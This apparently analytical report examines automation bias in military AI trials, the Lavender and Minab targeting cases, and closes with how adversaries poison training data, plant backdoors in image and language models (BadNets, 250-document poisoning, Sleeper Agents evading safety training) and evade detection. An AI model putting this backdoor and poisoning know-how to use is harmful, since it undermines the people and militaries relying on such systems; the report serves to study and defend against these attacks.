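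Kahn and colleagues publish two sets of switching rates and don't explain the difference. Their descriptive statistics give rates of 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for civilians, roughly double those in the table. Leaving out the rounds without advice can't account for the gap, because those were a ninth of the total and adding them back would lower the civilian rate only to about 0.20. The two sets probably count different rounds or divide by different totals. In both sets, cadets switched about 40 per cent less often than civilians.

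To measure actual mistakes, the researchers looked at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Those totals include the rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, based on a statistical model that adjusts for other differences. These estimates are a better measure of automation bias, but they are still on the low side because people who had already chosen the wrong answer had no need to switch to it.

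Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This is almost certainly an overstatement. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of those rounds included an AI adviser. That makes 519 rounds, and the reported total is 516. The total therefore seems to include the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

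If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, it gave right advice about 258 times, and the researchers count 229 of those as rejections. A rejection rate of nearly nine in ten is hard to believe. More likely, most of the cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. So the experiment gives decent evidence that cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians did, but very little evidence about whether they rejected good advice too often.

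### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and familiarity with AI protected them, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further, although the experiment didn't train anyone. A test of training would compare cadets before and after a course, or cadets who took it with cadets who did not.

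AI education doesn't clearly explain the gap either. Attending West Point predicted whether a person followed wrong advice, but background in AI and accuracy in the practice rounds did not. Other differences between the groups may explain the gap. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians answered in 2022, and the cadets had three more years of public experience with AI, including its mistakes. The civilians may also have paid less attention. They got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit and an unobstructed view. If they were guessing, they had nothing to lose by changing their answers.

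Horowitz, a co-author, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets aged about 22 also have little experience of working with a system every day, or under a superior who expects them to use it.

### Australian cadets and the camera

The Australian experiments used a simulated gun instead of a picture quiz. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 54 officer cadets in August 2024 and another 27 that September. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached a team member and took out either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera in one series of clips, a phone in the other). The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip run out.

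A third of the clips had correct text labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. The labels were like those that Athena AI, a commercial recognition tool, would put on the screen. Both the hopes and the fears about such tools depend on people acting on the labels, and the experiment tested whether they do.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. In the first round, the cadets made the right decision in 78.6 per cent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong labels. (The paper gives these figures for the camera series alone, but their average matches the rate for both series combined.) The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the second group. Overall accuracy dropped from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference,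 and cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones.

Many cadets mistook the oddly shaped camera in some clips for a weapon. In the researchers' model, when the footage was clear and the stranger wore military clothing, the chance of a right decision was 94 per cent if the stranger had a rifle and 32 per cent if the stranger had a camera. At that rate, the cadets would have shot about two in three of the people holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented these mistakes, but the researchers' model shows no benefit from one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with how often they would have shot people holding a camera.

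*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a second article on the same 81 cadets by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests that the cadets may have paid so little attention to the labels partly because their briefing warned them that labels could be wrong. People also tend to believe their own eyes over second-hand information. Many cadets reported that after spotting one wrong label, they distrusted all the later ones.

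In the blurred clips, the cadets most often said that correct labels helped them and wrong labels hindered them, but neither effect appeared in their shooting. They were also highly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. A gunner's own account of how much the AI influenced a decision would therefore be poor evidence in an inquiry.

A null result from so few people is weak evidence. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, correct labels could have raised or lowered accuracy on the blurred camera clips by about ten percentage points without the experiment detecting it. An effect of that size would matter to an army and to the people its soldiers might shoot.

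### Why the results differ

The quality of the advice probably explains much of the cadets' behavior. In both the West Point and the Australian experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. With only two possible answers, such advice is no better than chance, and it is best to ignore it. The Australian cadets could learn this by watching. The West Point cadets got no feedback after practice, but their reluctance to switch did not hurt their results on average. Neither experiment shows how soldiers would treat a system that is right 95% of the time.

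There is reason to think soldiers would be less suspicious of a consistently accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good record makes checking seem like a waste of effort. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, with software the Army had trained them to trust. None of these experiments reproduces that situation. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose that future tests use an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, which would help.

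The stakes also differed. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a strike, and their preference for human intelligence was strongest when the harm to bystanders would be greatest. The aircraft task described no victims of a wrong answer, and people followed the AI at least as readily as the human. Senior officers make a similar distinction. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated imaginary AI systems with different combinations of features. They trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured the officers' attitudes but not whether they would act on a system's output.

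Imagined stakes are also a limitation, because no lives depend on the answers and nobody is pressing participants to decide. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also take more care over a strike than they would on the hundredth target of a night shift. The Israeli result seems at odds with press reports that officers in Gaza approved the targets of an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Both could be true if soldiers are wary of AI only when they have time to think.

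The experiments provide little evidence about time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a hidden feature, so the effect of less time alone is unknown. Some of the Australian cadets complained that their 20-second clips felt too long. None of these studies tested fatigue or a high volume of decisions.

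Participants also received different information about the AI. One sentence about testing nearly doubled switching among the West Point cadets, and source data closed or narrowed the Israeli gap in the second experiment. The Australian cadets all heard a warning, so its effect can only be guessed. None of this information described how a model works internally, and an army could easily provide all of it.

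The wrong labels and verdicts in these experiments fell at random. An enemy who could control them would save them for moments when the operator could not check, such as the aircraft rounds with a feature completely hidden, and would leave the system accurate the rest of the time so that operators came to trust it. A low rate of automation bias with random errors is therefore weak evidence that operators would catch errors timed this way.

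### What is left of the reliance claim

Premise R1 of the reliance claim, that operators cannot check the reasons for an opaque system's output, was true of every adviser in the aircraft task. This mattered less than the claim suggests, because in the easier rounds the participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft, and when the AI was wrong the cadets rarely followed it. Opacity is most dangerous when the operator can check neither the reasons nor the answer, and Kahn and colleagues left rounds like that out of their count of errors.

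R2 is the premise that without reasons, reliance will follow something other than correctness. Reliance did follow a sentence about testing, whether the source was a person, and the cadet's own eyesight. Some of these cues can be good guides to correctness, such as a true statement about testing. Eyesight served the Australian cadets well for rifles but badly for an unfamiliar camera. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that when operators have no reasons to go on, how well calibrated their reliance is will depend on how good their other cues are.

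R3, the claim that such operators will follow some wrong outputs and override some right ones, is the best supported. Cadets accepted wrong advice in about 8 per cent of the rounds where the AI gave it, even though they could see the aircraft. The Australians did not measurably benefit from correct labels that could have stopped them from shooting people with cameras. Whether this happens "often enough to matter" depends on how many decisions a system informs. If operators accepted 8 per cent of wrong outputs, ten wrong outputs would lead to about one mistake and a thousand would lead to about 80.

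None of the experiments establishes that opacity causes these errors. The human analyst at West Point was as opaque as the system, and the cadets treated the two almost alike. To isolate opacity, researchers would need to give soldiers the same system at the same accuracy, with and without its reasons, and count both kinds of mistake. The second Israeli experiment comes closest, but it added evidence instead of reasons, and its main result is about approval.

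The experiments also don't support the common assumption that opacity makes soldiers trust a system too much rather than too little. Opacity leaves them dependent on what other people tell them about the system, which can raise or lower their trust. At West Point, the sentence about extensive testing made cadets more willing to switch, even though it had no bearing on whether the adviser was right. A false assurance from a supplier or commander could have the same effect.

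## What happened in war: Lavender in Gaza and Maven at Minab

The wary participants in the Israeli experiment had time to think and were not fighting a war. Press accounts of two real campaigns describe people approving AI-assisted targets much more readily. In Gaza, the dispute is about how closely officers checked the people whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as militants. At Minab, in southern Iran, several groups of reviewers reportedly examined a school and all approved it as a military site.

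### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel used at least two AI systems to find targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. One, the Gospel, recommended buildings. The Israeli military said publicly that analysts compare its recommendations with their own identifications. Another, Lavender, marked people. It became widely known in April 2024, when the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

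According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for similar features in everyone else, such as sharing a chat group with a militant or often changing phones. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was that the target was a man.

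That check catches only one kind of error. The officer would notice if Lavender marked a woman because she was using a militant's old phone, but not if it marked a man for the same reason or because he shared a militant's name. At 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 37,000 contains about 3,700 mistakes, though nobody claims that Israel attacked everyone on the list. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

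Even the 90 per cent figure may be too high. One officer told +972 that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as correctly identified.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about whether Lavender makes predictions. They may disagree less about how targets were checked, since officers may not have followed the directives.

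In December 2024 the Washington Post also described Lavender as producing a percentage score, which supports +972's account over the military's. But its sources said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. If these accounts are right, approving a name on the score alone was a lapse in some units, not the general policy. Logs of who opened which file, and for how long, could settle the question, but Israel has not published any.

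Even the harshest version is not clear evidence of automation bias. If the army told officers that they did not need to check the basis for the score, their quick approvals reflect the army's policy, as with the Patriot crews of 2003. They are weak evidence of what the officers would have chosen on their own, which is the kind of choice the experiment measured. Lavender's reported accuracy was also far higher than the accuracy of the AI in the two cadet experiments, which was wrong about half the time, so officers had more reason to accept its output.

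### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike in September. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which draws on that investigation, reports that two missiles struck the school and more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there has been no final count.

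The evidence that American forces carried out the Minab strike is strong, although the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours. An initial military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, and in September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe the same, according to *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

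The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the naval compound next door. The weapons apparently went where planners had sent them, but the planners were wrong about what was there.

The mission considered this the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It held that the United States had been reckless, because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building but neither updated its targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was military. Recklessness is a weaker charge than intending to kill schoolchildren, and is compatible with President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report.

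The mission had no access to Iran. Its report as a whole, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, relied on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and expert information, its chair told the Human Rights Council (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). According to passages quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission cited civil society organisations that thought outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation for the strike. An outside body could tell from satellite images that the site had changed, but it could not see what was on the planners' screens.

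The Pentagon's own investigators could see that, but nobody has published their findings. Their inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October, officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months, and advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing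 it. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not given the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article from The Atlantic.

The information below about how the targeting process worked internally therefore comes mostly from more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Their account is detailed and fits the satellite images, but some may have had reasons to blame another office or the software.

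### How an old label reached the target list

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dates the wall separating the school from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg concluded from commercial satellite images that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

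In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. But the note went into a system that was not connected to the primary database used for targeting, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted by The New Indian Express. That database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility for another seven years.

Reviewers might still have noticed the school in a picture. But NDTV cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show it. Commercial images already showed the walls and the playground in 2018, so an image from 2019 should have shown them too. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or too coarse. Or perhaps the school was visible, and officials took it for another building in what they already believed was a military compound. In that case, newer images alone might not have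 saved the school.

The reviewers were also in a hurry. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the strikes. If they had three days, a single team working around the clock would have had a little over four minutes per target, though several teams presumably shared the work. No public account gives the time anyone spent on Minab.

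The review of the Minab target probably took more than 20 seconds. The New Indian Express says the reviewers included intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (planners who develop targets and match weapons to them), legal advisers and commanders. Confidence that the target was a military site reportedly stayed high at every stage.

Five reviews protect little better than one if every group takes the label from the same database entry. Suppose each group would catch an out-of-date label half the time. If they checked independently, the label would get past all five only once in 32 times (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32). If they all relied on the same entry, it would get through about half the time. A lawyer who takes the label as given and asks whether it is lawful to strike an IRGC facility will correctly answer yes, even if the label is out of date.

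US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the operation, had a team of civilian-harm specialists, whose job was to identify people who might be hurt and find ways to avoid hurting them. Officials said the Pentagon had cut this team from ten people to one, and that nobody on it had looked at the Minab site beforehand.

### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one screen for planners and commanders. It recognises objects in images, matches weapons to them, and helps staff sort and rank targets. A fixed site that is already in a military database has a label, so the system doesn't need to recognise it. In the published accounts, the label "IRGC facility" came from the database, and nothing in them suggests that an image-recognition model misidentified a playground as a naval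 base.

It is still unclear whether Maven nominated the school. The Washington Post reported in March that the system was generating and ranking targets for the Iran campaign, but that describes its general use, not what happened with this site. Maven may have proposed the compound because the database listed it as military, or a planner may have taken it from an existing list and used Maven only to rank it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final decision on what to strike, which would be true in either case. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

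Accounts of the same Bloomberg investigation also differ on how large a role AI played. NDTV attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain". The Straits Times writes that over-reliance on AI contributed to it, along with flawed intelligence and old images. This more cautious account fits the reported facts better, because the wrong label predated the operation by years.

The most specific charge is that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times attributed this to officials involved in the inquiry. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Both statements can be true, because staff may have counted on a check that Palantir never agreed to provide.

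A mistake like that can lead planners to take a lack of warnings as a sign that the labels are current. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites on a list have out-of-date labels, and that planners believe the software catches nine in ten of them. They will expect 18 warnings and think that only about two bad labels remain once they have dealt with those. If the software does not check labels at all, it will give no warnings and all 20 bad labels will stay on the list, though a planner who thought about it might find the lack of warnings suspicious. There is no public account of how many warnings, if any, Maven gave before the strike.

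If staff approved the site because Maven raised no alert, they made an error of omission. Whether this was automation bias in the strict sense depends on what evidence was available to them. The 2019 note and the commercial images existed, but a reviewer with a few minutes and no link to the other system may not have been able to check either, so "over-reliance" is the safer description.

A source told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Maven previously had only a weak check of this kind or none, but not that Palantir had promised one. The new tools can't find a note like the one from 2019 unless someone connects them to the system that holds it. Staff will also need to know what the tools don't check, or they may make the same mistake again.

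### Which kind of opacity was at work

Of the four sources of opacity, learned computation explains the least about Minab. On the reported facts, the error was in the data, so researchers could have traced every weight and activation in Maven's models and found nothing wrong. If a planner had asked why the site was on the list, an accurate, clear answer would have been that the primary database classed it as an IRGC facility, but this would not have revealed the error.

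The planner lacked information about when someone had last confirmed the label, and from what image. An old date beside the label, such as "last confirmed 2012", would have taken a second to read and given a reviewer a reason to look again, though it would not have shown that the building was a school. Lack of time then made anyone less likely to look for the label's history. Secrecy became a problem afterwards, and it mainly affects Congress, the public and the victims' families, who still can't read the inquiry.

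The false belief about Maven's checks does not fit neatly under any of the four. Palantir's engineers could presumably have said whether the software tested the age of its data. The answer was not especially hard to understand, but it had apparently not reached some of the people who needed it. A clear manual or an hour of training might have fixed that. Minab therefore supports part of the reliance claim, since people followed a wrong output with great confidence, but it gives little support to the idea that they did so because nobody can read a neural network.

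A sceptic could go further and say that AI hardly matters to this story, because people can bomb the wrong building without machine learning. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases that should have caught the mistake did not have the embassy's current location.

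But AI probably made two differences at Minab. It helped staff process far more targets in the time they had, and if the share of bad labels stays the same, a longer list will contain more of them. It also seems to have encouraged people to trust it to flag outdated entries, which nobody expects a printed target list to do. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, people gave their approval at every stage, but as far as anyone has reported, none of them had information about the building that did not depend on the old label.

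## How adversaries tamper with models, and whether opacity helps them

No one has reported that the wrong label on the school in Minab was deliberate. An enemy could cause such an error on purpose, and the tampering claim is that opacity makes this harder to detect and therefore more attractive. The access an attacker needs and the signs an operator would see depend on what the attacker changes.

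| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What the operator would probably see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The scene, or the sensor's view of it; no access to the model | A wrong label or no label, on an object that may look odd to a person |
| Training data | A way to get examples into the data before training | Normal results until the trigger appears |
| Stored weights | The model file, or a place in its supply chain | Normal results, perhaps slightly less accurate, until the trigger appears |
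| Running computation | The device or its connections during use | Wrong output at chosen moments, from a model file that still matches its checksum |

### Striped trucks and radar reflectors

In June 2026 pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted in vivid stripes. Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, using drones such as the American-made Hornet. A Hornet operator reportedly picks an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone completes the attack. Experts told RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the stripes were meant to disrupt the drones' image recognition. If the stripes work, the software does not flag the truck. A Ukrainian spokesperson said that a human always authorises a strike, which guards against false alarms but not against missed trucks, unless someone is also watching the video.

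The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the pictures used to train recognition software are unlikely to include zebra-striped trucks. The people who painted the trucks therefore didn't need access to the drone's software or knowledge of its weights.

Any one pattern may not work for long. Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint. A truck with a swirling design has already appeared. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports that paint may do little against thermal cameras and that it makes a truck easier for a person to spot in open country. These are expert opinions, not measurements, and the Ukrainian spokesperson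 would not discuss specifics.

Opacity plays only a modest part in deceiving a drone with paint. Norman Wilkinson devised the original "dazzle" paint in 1917 to deceive human eyes, so that submarine commanders would misjudge a ship's speed and direction. Opacity does prevent the drone's developers from reading the weights to find out which patterns will defeat it, so they have to try many patterns themselves or wait for the enemy to try one. Once the paint is on the road, though, anyone watching the video can see the trick.

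People are less able to spot a trick in a radar image than in a photograph, because radar images are generally harder to interpret. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received at successive points along an aircraft's or satellite's path into one sharp image. *SAIPAS* (2025) proposes placing three-sided reflectors on and near a tank to mislead recognition software from a range of viewing angles, and tests the idea in simulation. An analyst might see a few extra bright spots in the image without suspecting a trick.

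*SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes an attack on a radar recognition network that exploits a weakness no enemy planted. A heatmap showed that the network's output depended more on the background than on the target, and the attack takes advantage of this by slightly warping the image. A research programme on hidden triggers run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, found similar flaws. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call them "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that learns to connect cows with grass. An enemy can exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one. An investigator who finds one may also be unable to tell whether anyone planted it, which would help an attacker deny involvement.

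### How a backdoor gets into a model

A backdoor gives an attacker more control than paint does, because the attacker chooses the trigger. The idea became prominent with Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches a target, a*. A dishonest trainer then has two aims:

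- accuracy(F′, V) ≥ a*
- F′(x) = l(x) ≠ F(x) whenever P(x) = 1

F is the network that honest training would have produced, F′ is the backdoored one, and V is the customer's test set. P(x) is 1 if the image x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants. The backdoored network passes inspection because it meets the accuracy target, and the rule for triggered images then lets the attacker control its output on those images.

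Gu and colleagues achieved both aims by poisoning the training data. They added copies of ordinary images with the trigger pasted in and a false label attached, then trained the network as usual. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on false labels just as it does on true ones, so the backdoor forms without further work by the attacker. This removes the tension between premises T1 and T2 of the tampering claim, because the attacker doesn't need to understand the finished network any better than its owner does.

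Their main experiment used a network that detects American traffic signs in photographs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and it was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 90.0 | – |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3 | 90.3 |
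| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2 | 93.7 |

The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. But a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, because the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the untampered network.

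Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues adapted the American network to Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish pictures. The adapted network got 74.9 per cent of clean signs right, slightly better than one adapted from an untampered original, but only 61.6 per cent when the trigger was present. A strengthened version of the backdoor cut accuracy with the trigger to 45.1 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs. So a buyer who adapts a downloaded model can inherit its backdoor even if the new training data are clean.

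*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on software that spots network intrusions, notes that good labelled data are scarce in military settings. Developers may therefore have to train on openly available data or adapt a model that someone else trained, and either could carry a backdoor.

The most worrying backdoors in military image recognition make a model miss objects. The truck from the earlier example would normally score 0.91, but with a certain pattern on its tarpaulin the score would drop sharply and the operator would see an empty road. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews backdoors that make a detector miss people wearing a particular T-shirt, and others triggered by an everyday object such as a basketball. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists flower stickers, cargo bags and exercise balls as other triggers.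 Researchers have also planted backdoors in networks trained on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles.

These results may overstate how well such attacks would work in the field. *BadDet+* cites research finding that a trigger pasted into a digital image often works poorly as a real object, for example on a traffic sign. A drone's camera would have to pick up a painted pattern clearly enough from changing heights and angles, through haze, on a vehicle covered in mud. The attacker usually can't test the pattern on the enemy's system first.

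### How little poison is enough

In the simpler of their experiments, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues created a working backdoor by poisoning a tenth of the training images. Few outsiders could supply that share of anyone's training data. Research on language models used to assume similarly that an attacker must control some fixed share of the training text, and for a large model even 0.1 per cent is an enormous amount.

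Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that made each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion text fragments in the largest models' training data, or 0.00016 per cent.

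The same pattern held when researchers adapted a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. An army that adapts a commercial model to its own reports therefore can't rely on adding more clean reports to offset a few poisoned ones.

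However, a backdoor that produces gibberish is of little use to an adversary, because an officer who asked for a summary and got nonsense would report a fault. A backdoor that left one unit out of every summary would be far more useful, but Souly and colleagues leave open whether such complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

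The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to CNAS, the paper's backdoored language models passed standard safety evaluations and kept their hidden behaviour through safety training. But Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not plant those backdoors during the initial training. The two studies therefore cover different parts of the route from a poisoned web page to a finished assistant, and neither covers all of it.

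DARPA's *AI Forge*, the Pentagon research agency's agenda for universities, considers it probably intractable to guarantee the integrity of internet-scale training data, so it calls for models that stay reliable even if some of their data are bad. It also calls for systems that keep learning during operations, because periodic retraining may be too slow for a changing battlefield, and accepts that this gives an enemy a permanent way to tamper with them. For example, an enemy could stage scenes to mislead a drone that learns from each day's footage.

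### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose that one test input in a million contains the trigger, and that a laboratory runs 100,000 random tests. The probability that at least one test contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the laboratory would need about three million tests.

Even this overstates the laboratory's chances of finding the trigger, because an attacker will choose one that normal inputs don't contain. For the handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in the bottom right-hand corner after checking that clean images were always dark there, so no number of clean test images would have revealed it.

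Testers might also hit the trigger by chance without realising it. A network that is 99 per cent accurate will make about 1,000 ordinary mistakes in 100,000 tests, and someone would have to notice that the triggered mistake had a different cause. Testers would learn little from coming close to the trigger, because the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned in their smaller experiments mostly behaved normally when given a similar phrase.

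Spot checks of the training data are also unlikely to find the poisoned documents. If documents average 1,000 text fragments each, a training set of 260 billion fragments contains 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. A team that read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Random tests still give good estimates of how often a system fails in conditions like those of the test. The estimate stops being useful when an enemy decides how often the trigger appears. An enemy could mark every truck in a convoy with a pattern that appeared in none of a million test images. Auditors can instead search a model for signs of a trigger, but how well this works depends heavily on the kind of model.

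### Altering the file or the running machine

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly doesn't need to poison its training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) describes such an attack on standard pre-trained image classifiers, the kind developers download from public websites. The attack makes a small, structured change in the network's last layers and covers it with random noise.

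They tried it on three types of network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew the original model's accuracy would probably notice a loss of eight points but could mistake a loss of 1.5 for normal variation. Across all their experiments, three published detection methods did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance.

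A checksum from an honest developer would reveal this change, however well the noise hid it. The checksum does not help if the developer planted the backdoor, or if the only available copy comes from the attacker.

A checksum of the model file also cannot detect interference with the machine that runs it. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, a 2023 experiment, combined a poisoned model with tampering on the link between a camera and its processor. The tampering added a mark to the corner of the image after the camera had captured it, so the scene itself looked normal. An operator watching through a different camera would see nothing to explain the model's label.

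An intruder with deeper access might instead alter a model's activations while it runs. DARPA lists this technique, called "activation steering", among possible ways to correct an AI agent that strays from its instructions. An enemy with the same access could push a model's output away from its instructions without changing its weights. This is an inference from a defensive technique, and there is much less public evidence for it as an attack than there is for data poisoning.

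### Backdoors that full access does not reveal

Work in cryptography suggests that opening up a model may not expose a backdoor hidden in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can detect certain backdoors efficiently, meaning in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. The paper contains two results, which differ in what the inspector may see, though people often quote them as a single theorem about all models.

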